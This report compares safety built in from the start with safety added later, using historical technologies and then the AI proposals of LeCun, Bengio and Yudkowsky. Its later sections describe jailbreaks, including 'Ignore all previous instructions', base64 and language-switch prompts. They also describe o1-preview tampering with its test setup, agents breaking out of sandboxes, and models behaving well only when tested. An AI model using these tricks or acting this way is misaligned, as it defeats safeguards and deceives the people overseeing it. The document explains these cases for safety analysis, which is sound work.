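# Safety designed in versus safety retrofitted: what the history of technology suggests about waiting to make AI safe

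## What it means to design safety in or to add it later

Engineers can make a technology safer while they are still designing it, or after people have begun to use it. Some technologies had their main safeguards before the public used them. Others reached millions of users years or decades before they had such safeguards.

That history is now part of a debate about when to make AI safe. AI companies are selling systems whose basic design may not last. One camp would wait to do the safety work until the right kind of system exists. Another wants developers to build safety into today's systems before they spread further. A third expects AI to follow what it takes to be the normal course of engineering, in which a company releases a product, sees how it fails and repairs it. All three appeal to precedent, so this report examines the history of internet protocols, industrial control systems,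 cars, missiles, nuclear reactors and operating systems.

### The terms

Designed-in safety means building a safeguard into the design before the technology is widely used. Bach (2021) gives the example of a parapet in *Prevention Through Design*, an account of work at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. A parapet added early in construction protects the roofers as well as everyone who goes onto the roof afterwards.

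A retrofit is a safeguard added to a finished design or to something already in use, like the handrail a family installs when a grandparent moves in.

A retrofit has to reach the installed base, which is all the units already in use, such as every wall socket in a country. Sockets also illustrate lock-in, where a design is hard to replace because so much else depends on it. Countries developed their own plugs in the early twentieth century. By the time talks on a common standard resumed in the 1950s, a switch would have meant replacing billions of sockets and appliances, according to *How standards ensure safety of world's plugs and sockets* (2025) by EVS, the Estonian standards body. But only the plug's shape is locked in. Countries with incompatible plugs still follow shared international rules on insulation and testing, so a locked-in design can leave a good deal of room for safety.

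A threat model consists of the designers' assumptions about who or what could cause harm, and how. For example, a household that locks the front door but leaves an upstairs window open is assuming that burglars will not bring a ladder.

### Three moments to measure from

Whether a safeguard is "early" or "late" depends on the milestone it is measured against. The choice of a technology's basic design, its first sale and the start of its mass use can be decades apart, so a safeguard may come after one of them and before another.

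The microwave oven is a convenient example. In 1946 Percy Spencer, a researcher at the American company Raytheon, noticed that a candy bar heated up near a magnetron, the vacuum tube that produces microwaves in a radar set. He fed the energy into a metal box, which is still the basic design. Sales to restaurants and commercial kitchens began the next year, at about $5,000 an oven. According to IEEE Spectrum's history of the microwave oven, a home model followed in 1955 but sold badly, and a countertop model came out in 1967 for $495. In 1976 only 4 percent of American families owned a microwave oven. Mass use came in the following decade. The Christian Science Monitor's *Microwaves, more microwaves, and more microwaves* (1988) reported an industry estimate that two-thirds of the country's 88.8 million households had one.

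The federal safety standard for microwave ovens was introduced during this period. *The Other Kitchen Debate* (Gamber, 2022) traces it to public worry about X-rays from colour televisions, which led Congress to pass a radiation safety law in 1968. Reports then emerged of leaking ovens, many with faulty door locks, at an army medical centre. In 1969 government scientists tested a random sample of ovens and found that about a third leaked more than the limit they were proposing. The resulting standard covers ovens made after October 6, 1971. Its current version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Performance Standards for Microwave and Radio Frequency Emitting Products*, limits leakage to 1 milliwatt per square centimetre before sale and 5 afterwards, measured 5 centimetres from the surface. Each oven must also have at least two interlocks, which cut off the microwaves when the door opens,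 and a monitor that disables the oven if a required interlock fails.

This safeguard came 25 years after the basic design and 24 years after the first sale, but at least five years before one in twenty American families owned a microwave oven. It covered only new ovens, so nobody had to repair the old ones, which were few compared with the tens of millions that followed. Manufacturers had warned that stricter limits would hold the product back, but annual US sales rose from 40,000 to a million by 1975.

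But manufacturers were already fitting interlocks before the rule, and ovens leaked anyway. After more tests in 1970, regulators cleared most models and blamed the leaks on poor maintenance. A safeguard that is designed in can still stop working in a restaurant kitchen, which is presumably why a monitor that checks the interlocks is worth having.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of why timing is so difficult. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, and they seldom do. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows what harm to expect, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

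Collingridge's own example, retold in Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but impossible to foresee air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Seventy years later the harms were obvious, but changing the car meant changing many other things that had grown up around it. Collingridge called this entrenchment, which is closely related to lock-in. The dilemma is more than bad luck because the process that reveals a technology's effects also removes control over it. As the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, those effects become evident only as people deploy the technology, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life.

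Collingridge thought that trying to forecast better was a hopeless response. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he assumed that decision-makers would be wrong, so he advised keeping technologies correctable, or "corrigible" in his word. A decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage before they correct it. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that in practice this means keeping several technical options open, choosing options with low fixed costs where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. Collingridge's examples of inflexible technology included nuclear power and the space shuttle, which had long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure.

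Collingridge admitted that correctability costs money, and Croy objects that nobody can work out the cost early on. If no one in 1908 could foresee smog, no one could have budgeted for monitoring it. Deciding how much to spend on correctability requires a forecast of how bad the mistakes will be, and Collingridge had ruled out such forecasts.

I think this objection succeeds against the strict version of the advice and leaves a weaker version standing.

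Some signs that a choice will be hard to change, such as a large investment and a long construction time, appear in the plans before anyone knows what will go wrong. Croy also points out that ignorance comes in degrees. The electric car was new in 1990, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Croy therefore makes only a modest recommendation, that developers keep at least some correctable options among those they pursue. So it is important to ask how much the designers in each historical case could have known at the time.

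### Accidents and attacks

Microwave ovens do not learn, so an interlock that stopped one in 1971 will still stop it today if someone maintains it. The oven standard also has to deal only with curious children and careless cooks, since there is no criminal trade in defeating oven doors. It requires at least one interlock to resist fingers, any object with a straight insertable length of 10 centimetres, and a magnet of specified strength.

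Attackers are different because they study the safeguard and change their methods. *Programming Satan's computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) draws the contrast for cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of messages that computers use to identify users and authenticate transactions. A protocol may have only two to five messages, yet people routinely found bugs in well-known ones years after publication, because a hostile opponent can alter the messages at will. *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (Schneier, 2001) compares Murphy's computer, which suffers random errors and mistakes, with Satan's computer, which contains an intelligent adversary who repeatedly tries to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time.

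Car theft shows that whether a safety fix comes early or late can depend on when people learn to exploit the weakness. An engine immobilizer prevents a car from starting without the electronic code in its key. In the 2015 model year it was standard on 96 percent of other makers' model lines in the United States but on only 26 percent of Hyundai's and Kia's, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025). Before 2020, theft claims for the two makes were close to the national average. Then instructional videos spread on social media, and many more people learned to exploit the weakness these cars had always had. By the second half of 2023 the claim rate was more than 11 times its level in early 2020, according to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024).

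Hyundai and Kia began the retrofit in February 2023, with software that lets a car start only if the key is in the ignition. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, put the number of affected cars already on the road at about 3.8 million Hyundais and 4.5 million Kias. Some could not take the software because they had no alarm system, and on the others it worked only if the driver locked the doors with the key fob. By December 2024, 41 percent of the eligible Hyundais in the Highway Loss Data Institute's data had the software.

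The software upgrade did help. Upgraded cars had 46 percent fewer theft claims than cars without it, after the analysts controlled for model year, location, driver age and other factors. They also had 50 percent more vandalism claims, possibly because thieves damaged the cars before discovering that they would not start. A coalition of states alleged that thieves could easily bypass the software and had done so, and OPB's *Hyundai and Kia agree to repair millions of vehicles* (2025) mentions a man whose car was stolen nine times, seven of them after a software fix. Claims on upgraded cars still fell during 2024, which suggests that thieves bypassed the software in some cases but far from all. Under a settlement described in the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Leads Multistate Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025), the companies agreed to offer a free metal protector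 for the ignition cylinder and to fit immobilizers to all future cars sold in the country.

A good safeguard against accidents, then, can be more or less finished, but one against attackers needs upkeep however early it was added. Attackers may also ignore a product until it is common enough to be worth their trouble. AI systems face both accidents and attacks. A chatbot can give dangerous medical advice by mistake, and a user can word a request to get around its refusals. Many AI safety researchers also worry that a capable system could work around its own safeguards while pursuing some goal, with no human attacker involved.

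### How a language model is made

A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers build one in two main stages.

The first and longer stage is pretraining. The developers take a very large corpus of text, cut it into short pieces called tokens, and have the model predict each token from those before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the penalty and repeats this across the whole corpus. The model learns a great deal of grammar, fact and reasoning in the process, because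 all of these help with prediction. But the penalty measures only how well the model predicts, so a pretrained model may continue harmful text, such as a recipe for poison, as readily as harmless text.

Post-training is the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, including its manners, refusals and values. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also have people or other models score its attempts, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This happens after developers choose the basic design but before they release each model, so whether it counts as a retrofit depends partly on whether one measures from the design or the release.

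The architecture is the basic plan of how the system represents information, learns and chooses its outputs. Most current language models use variants of the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which interprets each token by weighing its relation to others in the text. Making a transformer larger or training it on better data does not produce a new architecture. A system might need a new one to keep learning while in use, or to choose actions by predicting their consequences and comparing them with an explicit goal. Some current safety methods might not work on such a system. For example, a method that changes the probabilities of tokens cannot be applied to a system that does not choose tokens. Testing for dangerous abilities and limiting what a system can do without permission depend much less on the architecture.

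Both halves of Collingridge's dilemma now apply to AI. Today's models are well into their development, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites scholarship observing that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. Their possible successors are still easy to change, but nobody can yet study their failures in use. The computer scientist Yann LeCun is among those who have concluded that safety has to wait for the new design. The question is whether safety work should wait if today's AI designs will be replaced.

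## The case for waiting until the new architecture exists

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was chief AI scientist at Meta, now chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded to build a different kind of AI. He believes language models will never reach human-level intelligence, so making them safe does little for the systems that eventually will. Those systems do not exist yet, and he thinks nobody can make a machine safe before there is a design for it. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) said future systems should be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

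So LeCun favours designed-in safety. He would measure "early" from the choice of the next architecture, and he thinks engineers haven't made that choice yet.

### Why he calls language models a dead end

In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years at Meta, LeCun compared AI research to a highway towards truly intelligent machines and called language models an off-ramp. The Harvard lecture gave a mathematical reason. A language model writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

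P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 percent per token, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 tries. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that an answer never recovers from one. It does not apply to a model that notices and corrects its mistakes, or to a system that checks its answers and discards the bad ones. In 2024 LeCun listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models were not good for. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reported that by October 2026 he was pointing out that AI could prove mathematical theorems while robots still struggled with housework that a ten-year-old can do.

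In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a Google executive, LeCun explains this by describing systems in which a language model produces many candidate answers and a separate network picks the best. He does not count these as pure language models because they search for an answer, though in a primitive way. Programs and proofs also suit this method because a computer can check them. This is a fair defence of his theory, but it makes "dead end" a narrower claim than it was in 2024. It also allows for a successor that contains a language model, in which case some of today's safety work would carry over.

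LeCun's argument about fine-tuning has held up better. Developers can train a model on the common questions, he told Manyika, but the possible questions are infinite, and the model may produce nonsense on the rare ones. He was talking about competence, but the same reasoning applies to refusals, and he made that connection himself in Seoul on October 12, 2026. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he said that users can still get around a language model's restrictions with specially worded prompts and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain its behaviour completely.

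*얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that LeCun said at the same event that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. The two reports are compatible if he meant that fine-tuning makes such answers rarer but cannot guarantee that none occur.

### The turbojet

In his best-known analogy, reported by TechSpot, LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that questions about the safety of human-level AI were like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Turbojets did not exist in 1930, and engineers eventually made them extremely reliable.

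He expanded on this for TIME, saying that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing one that does not takes real expertise. Explaining how engineers did it would require a good deal of thermodynamics and mechanical engineering. On this view, listing the ways AI might go wrong is easy, and the harder work of designing a safe system cannot start because "we don't even have a good design for a superintelligent AI system yet".

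The case for waiting has some merit. A safety engineer in 1930 could have spent years on propeller hubs and learned little about the turbine blades of later jet engines. This fits the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's harms are hard to predict before it is developed and widely used.

### How the guardrails would work

LeCun first sketched the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper about how machines might learn as efficiently as animals and learn to reason and plan. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the proposal as six modules. One of them, the cost module, computes a number that represents the system's "discomfort", and the system acts to keep that number low. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an analysis on an AI safety forum,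 part of this cost plays the role that hunger and pain play in an animal, and it is hard-wired so that training cannot alter it.

By 2024 LeCun was calling the approach objective-driven AI. Such a system would choose an action as follows:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. The planner proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model, a network trained to predict what happens next, works out the state that would follow each action.
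4. A task objective measures how far the final state is from the goal.
5. Guardrail objectives, which LeCun describes as immutable, add a cost for any unsafe state along the way.
6. The planner repeats steps 2 to 5 for other sequences and carries out the one with the lowest total cost.

The cost of a plan is the task cost of its last predicted state plus the guardrail costs of all its predicted states.

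Suppose a factory cart has 20 seconds to bring a part to a workbench 12 metres away, and a worker is kneeling in the aisle. The task cost is the distance in metres between the cart and the bench when time runs out. The guardrail cost is 100 for every second the cart spends within a metre of a person.

| Plan | Predicted result | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight down the aisle | Reaches the bench, spends 2 seconds within a metre of the worker | 0 | 200 | 200 |
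| Around the shelves | Stops 2 metres short, passes nobody | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay put | Remains 12 metres away | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The cart goes around the shelves. With the task cost alone, it would have gone straight down the aisle.

In his lecture, LeCun identifies the method with model predictive control, an established technique in control engineering. His more ambitious version plans at several levels at once. To travel from New York University to Paris, a system would plan to reach the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires walking down to the street, with guardrails at every level.

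The scheme is attractive for safety because the check comes just before the action. A language model refuses a request because training has made refusal likely, and an unusual request may fall outside what the training covered. A planner would compute the guardrail cost of every plan it considers, including plans that no developer foresaw. If the design works, a clever prompt could change the task but not the guardrail. *Safety Implications* adds that engineers could inspect an explicit plan for catastrophic states before the system carries it out, provided they can read the world model's internal representations.

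### Where LeCun stands in 2026

LeCun left Meta to build such systems. AMI Labs states in *Real World. Real Intelligence* that its systems will be "controllable and safe" and will plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". The intended uses include industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare. The world models use a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of the future instead of every pixel. LeCun explained the idea to Manyika using the gas law that relates pressure to temperature without describing the motion of individual molecules. AMI Labs is still developing the technology, and 金融界 notes that it has yet to be shown to predict and plan reliably in complicated real settings.

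LeCun remains as confident as ever about the risks. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune interview published on October 1, he dismissed that year's incidents with AI agents, including the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He said the agents had done what people asked of them, and he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that are supposed to confine a program. He called such incidents "totally preventable".

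Eleven days later in Seoul, he made the positive half of the argument. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, quotes him asking how anyone could make sure a system acts safely if it cannot predict the consequences of its actions. According to 金融界, he conceded that building systems that check safety constraints before acting is not simple, but he considered it a solvable engineering problem.

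Bengio, his fellow laureate, draws very different conclusions from the same year. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he called for guardrails comparable to nuclear arms controls. He has also founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build AI designed to be trustworthy. Bengio and LeCun both want safety in the design, but they disagree about how dangerous today's agents are, and so about how much time there is.

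### What the guardrail cannot see

The guardrail in the factory is applied to the world model's prediction of the worker, not to the worker directly. If the model wrongly predicts that the worker will get up and leave before the cart arrives, the plan to drive straight down the aisle has a guardrail cost of 0 and a total cost of 0, the lowest of the three plans. The cart would then follow that plan and hit the worker, even though the guardrail worked as written.

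LeCun's lecture contains a partial answer. A good world model would represent several plausible futures, and the planner could prepare for the average of them or for the worst. Suppose the model assigns a 0.5 percent chance to the worker staying in the aisle. If the cart plans for the average, the direct route has a guardrail cost of 0.005 × 200, or 1, which is less than the 2 for the detour, so it drives straight ahead. If it plans for the worst case, the cost is 200 and it takes the detour. Planning for the worst case looks like the better choice for dangerous machinery, but it works only if the model includes the future in which the worker stays. Including every remote accident wouldn't solve the problem, because the cart could then hardly move.

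JEPA may add its own difficulty. It works by dropping the details it cannot predict, and LeCun told Manyika that animate objects are much harder to predict than inanimate ones. A guardrail cannot penalize harm to something the representation has left out. No competent engineer would accept a model that overlooked a whole worker, but the model might still drop a smaller detail, such as a hand beside a wheel.

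### Who writes the cost

The guardrail's penalty also has to be set correctly. If it were 0.5 per second instead of 100, the direct route's total penalty would be only 1, and the system would choose it. One remedy is to forbid unsafe plans outright, whatever the task is worth, and LeCun seems to have this in mind. He told TIME that a system with hard-wired objectives could not, by construction, produce an output that broke its guardrails.

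Designers must still decide what to forbid, and deceiving a customer is harder to measure than coming within a metre of a person. *Safety Implications* objects that the 2022 paper mentions guardrail terms without defining them or explaining how the system would learn to adjust their weight. Another forum post, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, concludes that the architecture could lead to controllable AI, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem in the module that holds the hard-wired cost.

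In the TIME interview, LeCun replies that designing guardrails is less difficult than people make out because it resembles designing laws for people. The comparison is reasonable, but it may help his critics more than him. Courts interpret laws with common sense, and legislatures amend them when somebody finds a loophole. A planner that searches thousands of permitted plans for the one that best meets its objective is in effect looking for loopholes, as a tax lawyer does. The first set of guardrails would therefore probably need amending too, so "immutable" should mean that the system cannot change them but its engineers can. Otherwise the design would fail Collingridge's test of corrigibility.

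Critics also worry that a capable planner would try to gain power. LeCun answers that the wish to dominate comes from the evolution of social species, not from intelligence, and that orangutans are clever but have no such wish. One commenter on *Safety Implications* counters that a system that chooses actions to minimise a cost function may seek power even without evolved instincts, because power is useful for reaching low-cost states. The orangutan example does not really address this argument, and designers would have to define power before they could build a guardrail against gaining it.

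### How turbojets became safe

TIME's editors added a note to the interview where LeCun described the decades of careful engineering behind today's airliners. They pointed out that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind aviation safety. Because these were passengers and not test pilots, the failures came after the aircraft had entered service. LeCun cited the turbojet as a reason to wait for a design, but engineers kept fixing it after it was deployed.

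In reply, he told TIME that nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people on an untested jet and sent it across the Atlantic, and that AI developers will test their systems too. He told the BBC that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it". According to 박, he said in Seoul that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets, and that a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear because AI improves gradually in many separate areas.

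Testing and gradual progress would limit the damage. But the rule against building unsafe machines helps only when people realise the danger in time. Aircraft makers tested their planes and still sometimes didn't realise the danger until passengers had died.

Gradual progress also makes it harder to say when the waiting should end. If AI changes step by step, perhaps through hybrids of language models and planners, there may be no particular day on which the new architecture exists and safety work can begin. LeCun's forecasts leave plenty of time for today's systems to spread. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he hopes for human-level AI within five to ten years. Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), which summarises his remarks at a summit in India in February 2026, reports that he expected machines to surpass human intelligence gradually over decades.

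His explanation of the 2026 incidents points to work that companies could do during those years. They can repair a safety defect such as a leaky sandbox whatever the architecture of the program inside it. The argument for waiting is much stronger for fine-tuning, which may not carry over to the next design.

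## The case for building safety in from the start

Yoshua Bengio agrees with LeCun that adding safety to a finished model is second best, but Bengio thinks the work should begin now. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, write that this work is already needed, because companies are giving AI agents goals that the agents then pursue in ways nobody authorised.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio attributes this behaviour to how developers train models. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text by people who were pursuing their own goals. Post-training then rewards it for completing tasks and pleasing raters, who often prefer flattery to the truth. He expects the misbehaviour to get worse as models improve unless developers change how they train them. If he is right, the fault lies in pretraining and post-training themselves, and training models further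 to refuse requests would only hide it.

### Six lessons from computer security

Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare safety fine-tuning with the long contest between hackers and software companies. The four authors, Bengio among them, draw six lessons:

1. Keep instructions separate from data. Attackers take over programs by getting a computer to treat their input as code. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one string, and for 22 months users could override OpenAI's instructions by typing "Ignore all previous instructions".
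2. Defenders lose an arms race when attacks are much cheaper than defences. Bloggers can maintain lists of working jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's refusals. A defence takes far more effort and often fails against the next kind of attack.
3. Security added to a finished system leaves gaps, as it did in internet routing.
4. Badly aligned incentives invite cheating. In a hacking test, OpenAI's o1-preview model found that its target had failed to start, so it connected to the software running the test and started the target itself.
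5. Good behaviour in a test proves little. Some malware checks whether it is on an analyst's machine and does nothing harmful there, and a capable model could do the same.
6. Where a failure would be catastrophic, engineers need formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its specification. Ordinary professional code has 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines. NASA spent about $30 million a year to get one 400,000-line program down to 0.01, which still leaves about four bugs.

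The history of memory errors is good evidence for redesign. After decades of patching, they still make up about 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities, while languages such as Rust and Python prevent nearly all of them. But nobody has an equivalent of Rust for chatbots. A chatbot is useful because it follows instructions in the user's text, so its developers can't simply forbid it to treat text as commands.

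### Fine-tuning and internet routing

The third lesson bears most directly on retrofits. The internet consists of separately owned networks, which exchange routes for traffic using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network announces that it is the destination for a block of addresses. Its neighbours pass the announcement on, each adding itself to the path, and a distant network that receives several paths picks the shortest. BGP has no built-in way to check that the first network owns the addresses. One mistake sent traffic between places in the United States by way of China. A network can also announce a short route to addresses it doesn't own and discard the traffic it receives.

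Williams-King and colleagues see the same pattern in language models. Most safety training comes after pretraining, when a model can already respond to far more kinds of input than the safety examples cover. GPT-4o mini refused to say what tools would cut down a stop sign, but did not refuse when the question was in base64, a code that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4o refused a question in Japanese about breaking a car, then answered when the user added a request to reply in English. The researchers suspect the safety examples were in English or in Japanese but never mixed the two.

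These examples are single prompts given to small or old models, and the base64 reply was mostly nonsense after an opening "definitely". They show that gaps existed, but not how much harm those gaps could allow.

BGP and fine-tuning also differ in why they are hard to repair. BGP's flaw is easy to describe, and engineers know a remedy, which is for networks to sign their announcements cryptographically, but it is hard to get thousands of independent networks to do it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace the model for every user at once, but it can't list every prompt the model should refuse, so it never knows whether the repair is complete. Developers who let people download their models have both problems, because they also can't recall the copies.

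Williams-King and colleagues concede that a secure layer on top of an insecure system can work. Encryption is such a layer for the internet. If a bank customer's message takes a detour through China, nobody there can read it, although someone could still discard it. The AI counterpart would be a separate system that checks what a model is about to do.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and Mindermann (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would predict events without trying to bring them about. They wanted it to check the actions of AI agents and to help researchers build smarter systems more safely. LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, models it on an ideal scientist who has learned the laws of nature and has no preference about how things turn out.

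*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which developers would first label the training data by source. If a company has written that its product is safe, the data would record that the company wrote this on a certain date, leaving whether the product is safe as a separate question.

They would then train a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would reach after updating some prior beliefs on all the data. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, a property the researchers call consequence invariance. A chatbot trained on ratings can score higher by flattering the raters, but flattery would not raise the Predictor's score.

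In use, a separate program called the scaffold proposes actions, and a guardrail blocks any action whose risk, as the Predictor estimates it, is too far above the risk of doing nothing. The guardrail compares the two risks in log-odds, which for a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose a software update has a 1 percent chance of taking down a hospital's records system, compared with 0.1 percent without it. The log-odds are −4.6 and −6.9, a difference of 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 2 would block the update.

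The Predictor could itself turn out to be dangerous, for instance by understating risks so that harmful plans get through. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions,

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If we take all the Predictors that could come from random starting weights and group them by how far they are from the training target, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million.

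The strength of the bound depends on R and C. The researchers expect R to be tiny because a complicated disaster would require the Predictor to understate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards that pattern. They have not measured either number, and the labelling step has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. If the abilities that make a Predictor accurate also tended to make it dangerous, C could be large and the bound would provide little assurance. The result also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or queries written to deceive the system.

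LawZero is the best-known project for designed-in safety. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, and in September 2026 it secured 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first would be a guardrail for other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini, which would make it a retrofit.

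### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, again including Bengio, went further and proposed that an AI system come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Besides a world model, which LeCun's design also has, this requires a safety specification that defines what must not happen and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the factory cart described earlier, the specification might forbid touching a person, and the verifier might prove that the chance of contact is below one in a million per hour.

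The proof has the same weak point as LeCun's guardrails, because it does not cover futures that the world model leaves out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore recommends that, where feasible, the world model allow for more futures than can occur.

ARIA, a British government research agency, tried to put the idea into practice through Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched. One strand was to support a general-purpose method for producing AI systems with such guarantees. ARIA (2025) said in a November 2025 interview that its staff decided to stop that strand while they were still choosing whom to fund. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page attributes the change to the rapid advance of frontier AI. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and the programme now concentrates on tools for mathematical proof and on cybersecurity.

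ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* proposes letting "fleets of AI agents" produce formally verified products such as software. It cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that might have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The agents don't need to be trustworthy for this, because a separate checker can reject a bad proof.

### Work that can come before the architecture

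LeCun and Bengio's camp disagree with each other about whether anyone can do useful safety work before the right architecture exists. ARIA's experience partly supports each side. Within two years of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the agency dropped its plan for a new way of producing AI systems, as LeCun might have predicted. But it kept and expanded the proof tools, which apply to software whether a person or a machine writes it. Those tools also became more useful as language models improved, so waiting has a real advantage for some safety work.

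Requirements can also be set early. An airline in 1930 that knew nothing about turbine blades could still have insisted that any future airliner be able to stay in the air with one engine stopped. Consequence invariance is such a requirement. It restricts what training may reward, and it would make as much sense for a successor to the transformer as for the transformer. LeCun's guardrail objectives are also a requirement set before the system existed, so his position is closer to Bengio's than the turbojet analogy suggests.

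### Failures that allow no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers could not always repair an unsafe AI system. If repair were always possible, starting late on safety would only add expense and lead to some accidents. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they use nuclear reactors, space probes and computer security to show how hard it is to get a complicated system right the first time. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die.

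*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into two periods. Before, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone. After, they could do it if they preferred to. Developers can test their safety methods only Before, but the methods have to work After. The supplement compares this to testing whether a colleague called Bob would be a safe dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob might behave well there because the townspeople could still beat him up, so the test would reveal little about what he would do with an army.

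Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, adds that a built-in repair mechanism does not solve the problem, because it can fail too. NASA built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, after six years on Mars, the lander received an update meant to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. This complicates Collingridge's advice to keep technology correctable, since the correction itself ended the mission.

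The loss was final for the lander but not for NASA, which could build other probes. The same is true of Yudkowsky's reactor example, Chernobyl. According to a commenter in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, at least two people had described in classified reports how this type of reactor could explode in the circumstances in which it later did. The authorities considered the technical fix too expensive and relied on a rule in the manuals, but the control system did not display the number operators needed to follow it. They made the fix after 1986. These cases show that first attempts often fail, and sometimes that people ignored a warning. In every case, people were left to learn from the failure, so the claim that an AI failure could leave nobody to learn from it has to rest on arguments about AI.

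### How much carries over

Several researchers have disputed the emphasis on a single critical moment. The same discussion collects their replies, some from 2022. Paul Christiano expects to learn a lot about alignment from "experiments and trial and error". Sam Marks points out that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. Joe Carlsmith writes that "you do still get to learn from non-existential failures".

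Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never denied any of this, and that the question is whether people will learn enough. Another participant calls this a quantitative disagreement about how much transfers from weaker systems to the ones that matter, and thinks the post does not resolve it.

Suppose a superintelligent system could have 20 independent fatal flaws, and work on weaker systems catches each with a probability of 95 percent. The chance of catching all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. At 99.5 percent per flaw, it is about 90 percent. So two people could agree that experiments teach a great deal and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

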